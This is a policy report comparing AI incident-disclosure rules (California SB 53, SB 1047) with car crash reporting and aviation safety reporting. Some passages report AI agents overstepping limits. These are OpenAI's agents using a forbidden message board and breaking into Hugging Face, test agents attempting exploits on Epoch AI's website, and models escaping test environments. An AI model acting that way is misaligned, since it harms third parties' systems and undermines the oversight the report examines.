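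The supply of qualified people is a constraint, because the California emergency office has to compete for the same few experts with the companies whose accounts it must question. Of the contributors to the Carnegie guide, for example, one has since joined the office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

California has begun to move beyond disclosure. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system to certify organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then called for recommendations on a wider definition of incidents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and verifiers stationed inside the labs. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, released on November 18. They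 include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an emergency shutdown.

None of this is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the proposals and that he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare. The decision to call a special session will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting" and independent verification (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The September order gives the state until May 2027 to publish criteria for verification organisations and until December 2027 to set up the auditors' registry. If the bills pass this winter, California could require companies to undergo verification before deciding who is qualified to do it.

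## Crash reporting for self-driving cars

SB 53 has so far produced almost no public record, so we have to look outside AI labs to see how a reporting duty works in practice. Self-driving cars are a good example. In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, invited developers to publish safety reports, and in 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. Both arrangements are still running.

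### The voluntary self-assessments

In September 2017, NHTSA recommended that companies testing or deploying automated cars publish an assessment of how they were addressing safety. Its guidance listed 12 topics, including cybersecurity, protection of passengers in a crash, and what the car does after a crash. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gave an example of the summary information a company might provide. NHTSA said a company could rely on industry practice, its own practice or any other appropriate method, and it set "no stipulations regarding format or publication".

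Few companies published safety self-assessments at first. Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* found that only Waymo, Google's sister company, had done so, and likened Waymo's assessment to marketing. Consumer Watchdog campaigns for binding rules, so it was not a neutral reviewer, but carmakers were open about their lack of interest. Consumer Watchdog reported that Honda had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future", and Hyundai said it would not release anything for the time being.

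By early 2019, NHTSA could name 12 companies that had published a voluntary safety self-assessment. In August 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies, not including Tesla. NHTSA had also removed nine dead links, including those for Uber, Lyft and Argo AI. The index only links to documents on companies' own websites, so the public can lose access to an assessment if a company closes or redesigns its site.

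### What the 2021 order requires

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 carmakers, ride-hailing firms and technology companies (Inside Global Tech, 2021). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on an existing statute that lets the agency order anyone to file reports, so the agency did not need a new law.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash reporting rules and distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system can steer and control speed together, but a human must watch the road throughout.

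| Deadline | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company hears of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with someone outside a car, such as a cyclist | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with over $1,000 of expected damage, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | None |

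A crash falls under the reporting rule if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company is not exempt from reporting just because its software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the claim. This is a much lower threshold than in SB 53, under which an AI developer may first have to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased.

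Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, the penalty for a single missing report would exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million after 36 days.

### The easing of 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the second amendment, which in 2023 added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. Companies still had to report the worst crashes within one day and file an update within ten days.

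The third amendment took effect in June 2025, as part of a Trump administration programme to remove barriers to automated vehicles. It replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one. It also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, most duplicate reports of the same crash, and reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car.

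NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency was relaxing its one-day deadline for crash reports. Companies had complained that the deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway. It was therefore relaxing a legal duty partly because it expected companies to disclose such crashes voluntarily.

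NHTSA estimates that the changes cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The remaining hours would cost the industry about $2.4 million in labour, or an average of roughly $22,000 for each of 110 companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, was among those that questioned the estimates. NHTSA replied that some reports are complex but many are straightforward.

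The paperwork estimate, which assumes 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, may be too high for now. NHTSA received reports of 1,304 crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025, or about 2,400 a year. Unless updates and new fleets add many more reports, the actual paperwork would be closer to a quarter of the estimate.

The order came up for renewal in 2026, and most of the 14 public comments supported it. State vehicle administrators backed a three-year extension in AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) records that the Alliance wanted five business days instead of five calendar days. Other commenters also wanted mileage figures, near misses, or independent checks of what companies reported.

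NHTSA refused both sides, arguing that near-miss reports would add to the burden and that verification would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA is drafting a permanent regulation to replace it.

### What NHTSA learned from the reports

Before 2021, NHTSA heard about crashes of automated vehicles haphazardly, through the media, the police or companies that chose to contact it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists 517 alleged crashes with automated driving and 787 with driver assistance that were reported to the agency under the eased reporting rules in the second half of 2025. By July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Some of these investigations and recalls might have happened without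 the reporting order, since NHTSA also gets complaints from drivers.

The order is probably most valuable for crashes too minor to make the news. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing automated cars in Texas, after 16 crashes. Each car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and only one crash caused an injury, a minor one. A local reporter might have ignored any one of these crashes, but together they suggested that the software changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for obstacles. That August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update the software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

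Mandatory reporting also covers companies that disclose little voluntarily. Tesla has no self-assessment in NHTSA's index, but it has to file crash reports. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four from the summer of 2026. Tesla classified one as a collision that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car from elsewhere, which is relevant because the car is sold on its ability to drive itself.

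### Crash counts without mileage

Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the number of crashes they report doesn't show whose cars crash more often per mile. For example, a company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has one crash per million miles, while a company with only ten crashes in two million miles has five. Avride told reporters that its crashes had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, but nobody can check this from the reports alone.

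Companies have a fair complaint about misleading comparisons, and NHTSA largely agrees. The agency describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The obvious remedy would be to require companies to report mileage, but NHTSA declined because of the extra burden. It can still demand mileage figures in an investigation.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page lists other problems. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data after every crash may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, simply because it knows about more of them. Many cars with driver assistance belong to private owners and send back little data, so their makers may not learn of a crash. Two companies may report the same crash if they have different information about it. Some companies have also confused automated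 driving with driver assistance on the form.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields that best explain why a crash happened: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA can read them, but the public often sees only a note that the company has claimed confidentiality.

Waymo goes well beyond these requirements. It publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel and compares their crash rates with those of human drivers. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million such miles, its researchers took their crash counts from the reports Waymo had filed under the order. Outsiders can compare the counts with NHTSA's public files, although they mostly have to trust Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's voluntary disclosure is more credible because it is partly based on reports that would be illegal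 to falsify.

Waymo also has a commercial reason to publish its mileage, because the comparison favours it. A company with a worse record can leave its mileage out, much as the makers of high-fat salad dressings left off nutrition labels.

Crash reports miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). By then, the administration was also working on rules for how automated cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at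 Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

The order faced its hardest test in San Francisco, where at about 9:29 p.m. a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software mistook the crash for a side-on collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She was severely injured.

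Much of what the public knows about the aftermath comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The lawyers, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's.

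A Cruise engineer concluded from the data that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that day.

| Date | Audience | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3 | Reporters | A clip that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | No |
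| October 3, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA, in a video meeting | The full video, which froze and which the presenter may have paused at the impact | No |
| October 3, 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; most Cruise staff recall the full video, but DMV officials do not | Not in words |
| October 3, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | A copy of the full video | Yes, to anyone who watched it through |
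| October 3, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | The one-day crash report | No |
| October 10 | NHTSA | The ten-day report, stating that there were "no updates" | No |
| November 3 | NHTSA | The 30-day report | Yes |

The order required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so the first two reports should have included the dragging. Cruise had left the reports largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one, although others at the company did. A deputy general counsel, one of the people who had to approve the first report, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" in notes from a meeting held to prepare for NHTSA.

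Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a belief that the video needed no explanation. Employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that same day. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which a company set on a cover-up would be unlikely to do.

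Cruise treated the press differently. Its leaders discussed correcting their first public statement but decided against it. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, well after senior members of the communications team knew this was false. The vice president for communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The public first learned of the dragging on October 6, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

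The Cruise case is an unusually clean comparison of voluntary and mandatory disclosure, because the same people had the same evidence on the same day. Cruise tried to show the whole video where it felt obliged to, but cut it short where it did not. The legal duty clearly affected its behaviour, but not enough to produce an accurate written report.

NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video, which it had asked for on the morning after the crash. If it had relied on the written reports, the agency might not have found out for a month. On October 16, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Two of the four incidents it cited were known only from social media.

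The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24, three weeks and a day after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise then recalled its software, laid off much of its staff and replaced its senior management.

The fines that followed were small. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and, in September 2024, $1.5 million to NHTSA for its incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. This admission is hard to reconcile with the less severe findings of its own lawyers. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

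The crash-reporting order made the omission an offence and produced dated reports that investigators could compare with Cruise's internal messages. Without the order, Cruise could have argued that it had answered every question it was asked, and some employees did argue that. But a reporting duty alone would not have taken Cruise's cars off the road. California could impose the suspension, which was the most damaging penalty, because Cruise needed a permit to operate.

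California's own reporting rules also had a gap. The state has a collision form with space to describe the crash, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars with a testing permit. The car in this crash had a commercial deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form. On that reading, the state got less detail about a car's crashes once it was carrying paying passengers.

Cruise had also contacted NHTSA promptly after the crash, without waiting for a deadline. Such early contact was one reason the agency dropped the one-day report in 2025. The Cruise case suggests that a prompt call is a poor substitute for a written account, since a company can call quickly and still leave out the most important fact.

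### From cars to AI agents

Robotaxis resemble AI agents in that the company holds most of the records and no driver can give a separate account. The Avride investigation suggests that a regulator who collected many minor reports about AI agents could also spot faults that no single customer would notice.

The main difference between a car crash and an AI agent's mistake is that a crash is a physical event, which usually leaves damage and often brings police, an ambulance and people with phones. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, news stories and complaints to see whether anything is missing. On the morning after the San Francisco crash, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could work out from footage on social media that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An AI agent's mistakes often leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to check.

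A crash is also easy to define. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition so that companies would not have to judge what to report. The observable events that LawAI proposes for AI, such as a model escaping its test environment, are almost as easy to define, but the developer still has to detect them.

Driver assistance is the closer comparison for many agents. Carmakers sell it to private owners and may learn of a crash only if the owner calls. Similarly, a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot see what agents built on it do. A duty to report incidents only after receiving notice of them would produce few reports from such a developer, even an honest one.

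Even with self-driving cars, regulators depend on bystanders for evidence when there has been no crash. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes, and the evidence submitted with the petition consisted of three video links. Bystanders would have nothing to film if an AI agent exceeded its permissions inside a company's network.

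## Voluntary safety reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of dangers in American aviation that leave no wreckage or video. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have used it to report near misses and their own mistakes. NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, funds it. People in aviation widely credit the ASRS with making flying safer, which makes it the best counterexample to the claim that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

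NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash on December 1, 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

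### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude and passes close to another plane. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot can describe the event on a form and send it to NASA rather than the FAA. The form has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and one may phone the pilot to clarify something. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved. It date-stamps the identification strip, returns it to the pilot as a receipt without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. The anonymous version may go into a public database.

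The pilot gets two kinds of protection. NASA will not tell the FAA who filed the report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. The FAA may still hear about the event from another source, such as the controller. The pilot can then produce the receipt, and the FAA will neither impose a fine nor suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
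- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbor. This one is narrower than an amnesty because the FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding prevents another waiver for five years. Pilots can report as many mistakes as they like, but they cannot repeatedly avoid penalties for violations that the FAA proves independently.

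Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. If someone reports one to ASRS anyway, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the name attached.

### What the reports have exposed

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Its analysts have issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix the hazards, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

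In 2023, one of these alerts concerned a holding pattern, a loop that planes fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop in different directions, though neither chart would have looked wrong on its own. A pilot could have followed the chart correctly and still flown where the controller did not expect a plane. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and planned to correct the charts that October.

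Another alert that year led Los Angeles airport to promise to paint a larger X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. The airport pointed out that the area already met the relevant standards, so an auditor checking only for compliance would not have reported a problem.

ASRS cannot order such repairs. NASA says it also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Its reputation is based on repairs like these and the judgment of people who use it, not on a measured fall in crashes.

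### Why pilots are willing to report

Individuals and companies have different incentives to report safety problems. A pilot who reports a confusing chart loses little and may be on board the next time someone misreads it, whereas a manufacturer has much more to lose by reporting a fault in its own product. The pilot is also rarely the only witness, so a controller or another crew member can report the same event.

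It also matters that a neutral agency receives the reports. The FAA turned to NASA because it expected pilots to distrust a program run by the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA does not let ASRS analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA reports that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

This voluntary system depends on compulsory ones. A promise not to suspend a licence has value only because the FAA can suspend it. Congress also requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate every civil aviation accident and serious incident, as its chairwoman explains in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Airlines cannot avoid these investigations by withholding voluntary reports.

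### What the reports cannot show

The FAA warns that data from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) should not generally be used to determine trends. Some people have never heard of the system, some have more reason than others to report, and some file mainly to reduce the consequences of breaking a rule. NASA doesn't investigate reports except when it issues an alert, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far a plane fell in turbulence.

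If reports of close calls at one airport rise from 20 to 40 a year, the danger may have doubled, or twice as many pilots may have chosen to report. The total number of reports nationally fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall does not show that each flight had become safer.

Another weakness is that reports of a danger may not prevent an accident. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter hit an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Pilots had warned of this danger for years. Copp, Sisak and Kessler (2025), in *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision*, found nearly a dozen very similar near misses in a federal database. The television station KVIA reported that NASA's database held reports of 23 near collisions between passenger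 planes and helicopters at the airport since 1988.

Other sources gave very different counts. The NTSB (2026) found more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. FlightGlobal reports that the board also counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" there between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 4,700 a year. These figures use different definitions, so their ratio is not a reporting rate, but they show that a reader of ASRS could have learned little about how often aircraft came close to each other.

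People had voluntarily disclosed the hazard, however, and the main problem was the regulator's failure to fix it, not the number of reports. Homendy said the FAA could have used the data at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the agency neither analysed the repeated encounters sufficiently nor acted on them in time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

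ASRS depends on what frontline staff can see, and Boeing had not told airline pilots about MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Indonesian investigators found that another crew had struggled with the same software on the same Lion Air plane the day before it crashed. That crew landed safely, but their written report omitted important symptoms, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem was. As with TWA 514, information from an earlier near miss did not reach the people who needed it.

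The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a federal fraud conspiracy charge. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but they did not correct the mistake. The group then left MCAS out of its training report. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

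The 737 MAX needed government approval, and Boeing had no right to deceive the FAA, so the case is not simply a failure of voluntary disclosure. The approval process failed because the FAA depended on Boeing for its information. A law requiring approval before an AI system's release could fail the same way if the regulator had to rely on the developer's account of its own tests.

Aviation also has voluntary programs for companies. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), a company discloses an apparent violation directly to the FAA, not to a neutral body as in ASRS. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) applies to manufacturers and to organisations that do certification work on the agency's behalf. These programs help only if the company recognises a violation and chooses to disclose it.

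### Confidential reporting for AI

Existing databases cover publicly known AI incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Without that, investigators may know what an agent did but not why. A body that keeps reports confidential could collect such material, and GovAI has recommended that governments test safe harbors for early, honest reports.

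AI companies have tried anonymous reporting on a very small scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

A system closer to ASRS would accept reports from individual employees. An engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents using a forbidden message board in May 2026 could have reported it without waiting for executives to decide whether it mattered. A neutral analyst could then have warned other companies. But removing names from reports protects people less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, while only a handful of companies could have run that hacking test, and perhaps only a few employees had seen the message board.

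Anonymity would also harm the public more if it covered companies rather than pilots, because a regulator can do without the name of a pilot who made a mistake but needs to know if one developer's agents keep escaping. A safe harbor could instead waive the penalty but still give the regulator the company's name. If it used the FAA's conditions, OpenAI would have had until early June to report the message board. The waiver would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which is closer to an accident.

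Such a waiver would have done little for OpenAI under SB 53, because the law did not require it to report the May events. Protection from lawsuits could help the company more, since California has cited OpenAI's own disclosures in court. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether earlier warnings from careful companies justify giving up evidence that might help punish reckless ones.

AI companies set their own rules for what to report. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would track, investigate and disclose its models' misbehaviour. OpenAI published six reports alongside it.

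Two smaller organisations went further that November, each publishing an account of the same incident. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, was running tests in October when its agents misbehaved on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

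The technology adviser Mark Neely observes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026) that no regulator required either account. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that anyone running such tests should, at minimum, obtain informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the agents, and report fully afterwards.

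Neely acknowledges that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open, but thinks the certainty that the other would publish disciplined them. This explains Trajectory's candour better than Epoch's. Trajectory sells careful testing and would have looked much worse if only Epoch had described the failures, while Epoch owned the affected website and had less to hide.

### Whether a mandate makes people less candid

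People who expect punishment may report as little as the law allows. ACSF (2026), a review by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, argues that crews describe their own errors more fully when the regulator will not use their reports against them. The Cruise crash gives some support to this argument, because the company's first two compulsory written reports left out the dragging, although the video Cruise sent NHTSA showed it.

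Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Air traffic controllers must file occurrence reports and also have a voluntary program, and filing with ASRS does not excuse anyone from a report that another rule requires. The NTSB investigates accidents whether or not the people involved want to talk. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against punishing every reported mistake than against requiring any reports.

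A voluntary program cannot protect candid reporting if employees' own managers undermine it. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* relays testimony that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made a facility look bad. Employees of AI companies could face the same pressure.

An AI law could similarly require a named report when an agent breaks into another company and protect people who report near misses. Break-ins and near misses would sometimes be hard to tell apart, because staff who see the first signs of trouble, as OpenAI's staff did in May, may not know where it will lead.

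## What mandatory rules cost: SB 1047 and the GDPR

Mandatory AI rules would arrive much faster than aviation's, which developed over decades, and would govern an industry whose products change every few months. Opponents argue that such rules would do more harm than they prevent, and made this case most fully in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that went well beyond disclosure. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

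### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train.

| Stage | The developer's duties |
|---|---|
| Before training | Guard the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
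| Every year | Hire an independent auditor, publish the audit report, and send the state a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive |
| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill also banned developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by an unsupervised model, or something comparably grave. Developers made the first judgment about risk without needing official approval, and the attorney general could sue if they judged badly.

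Under SB 1047, the penalty for a violation that caused harm or threatened public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

SB 1047 also defined a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, would have counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably increase that risk, but it would have been harder to avoid reporting the incident than under SB 53.

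### The opponents and their reasons

Much of the industry opposed the bill. Transformer's *Wiener* lists as opponents the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance (backed by Meta and IBM) and partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI safety, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that he would ideally leave it to Congress too. Two years later, Congress has not passed such a law.

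Some objections exposed drafting mistakes. An early version of SB 1047 exempted developers from most duties if they determined, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer has to train a model before testing it. A California Assembly committee agreed in June 2024 that the provision was confusing and removed it.

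Open models were a harder problem to fix. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and change it. The Chamber complained that such a developer could not shut down copies it did not control and might be liable for what other people did with them. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the developer still had to consider what altered copies might do.

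The committee's analysis shows how demanding this was. Under the bill, responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model, meaning gave the finished model extra training, only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That was almost a third of the computing power that brought a new model under the law. A model's behaviour can change after far less training. OpenAI had reported that it begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

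In August, Wiener also agreed to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model from the bill's obligations, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. This protected small developers who adapt open models, but it left the original developer to anticipate their changes. The final bill required only reasonable care. Even so, a company that has published its weights can't take them back, so it can't cut off a dangerous user as a company with private weights can. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all supporters of open AI, also objected to vague definitions and to computing thresholds that would soon be out of date.

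### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

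He did not defend leaving companies to regulate themselves. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If size is a poor guide to danger, the threshold has the same flaw in SB 53. But mistakenly covering a harmless large model does less damage when a law only requires a report, because the developer just has to do some unnecessary paperwork. Under SB 1047, the same mistake could have delayed a useful product or exposed its developer to a lawsuit.

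### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has made the best-known recent version of the argument about competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called a plan for federal legislation by Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, but he said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

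The arithmetic supports his argument if a law covers companies of every size. Suppose that complying costs any company $3 million a year in staff, lawyers and testing. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.6% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend 30%. The smaller company might drop the product or sell itself to the larger one.

A revenue threshold removes most of this problem. If the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, the company with $10 million pays nothing, and a company that grows past the threshold loses 0.6% of its revenue, which is too little to discourage growth. Small companies could still pay indirectly if they build on a large developer's model and the developer raises its prices.

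Computing thresholds protect small companies less well, because computing gets cheaper. In October 2026, Sacks complained that a bill drafted by Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Suppose a training run of that size costs $10 million and the price halves every two years. After four years it would cost $2.5 million, and the same threshold would cover much smaller companies. SB 1047 avoided this by also requiring a training cost of $100 million, but a dangerous model could then fall outside the law once it cost less than that to train.

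Opponents of mandates therefore have to choose between two of their own arguments. Newsom's suggestion that small models are as dangerous as large ones is a reason for the law to cover more companies, while the claim that compliance would ruin start-ups is a reason for it to cover fewer.

The charge of capture also concerns companies' motives for seeking regulation. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert told Fortune that the company might partly want to protect its lead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Karpf (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and asking whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all.

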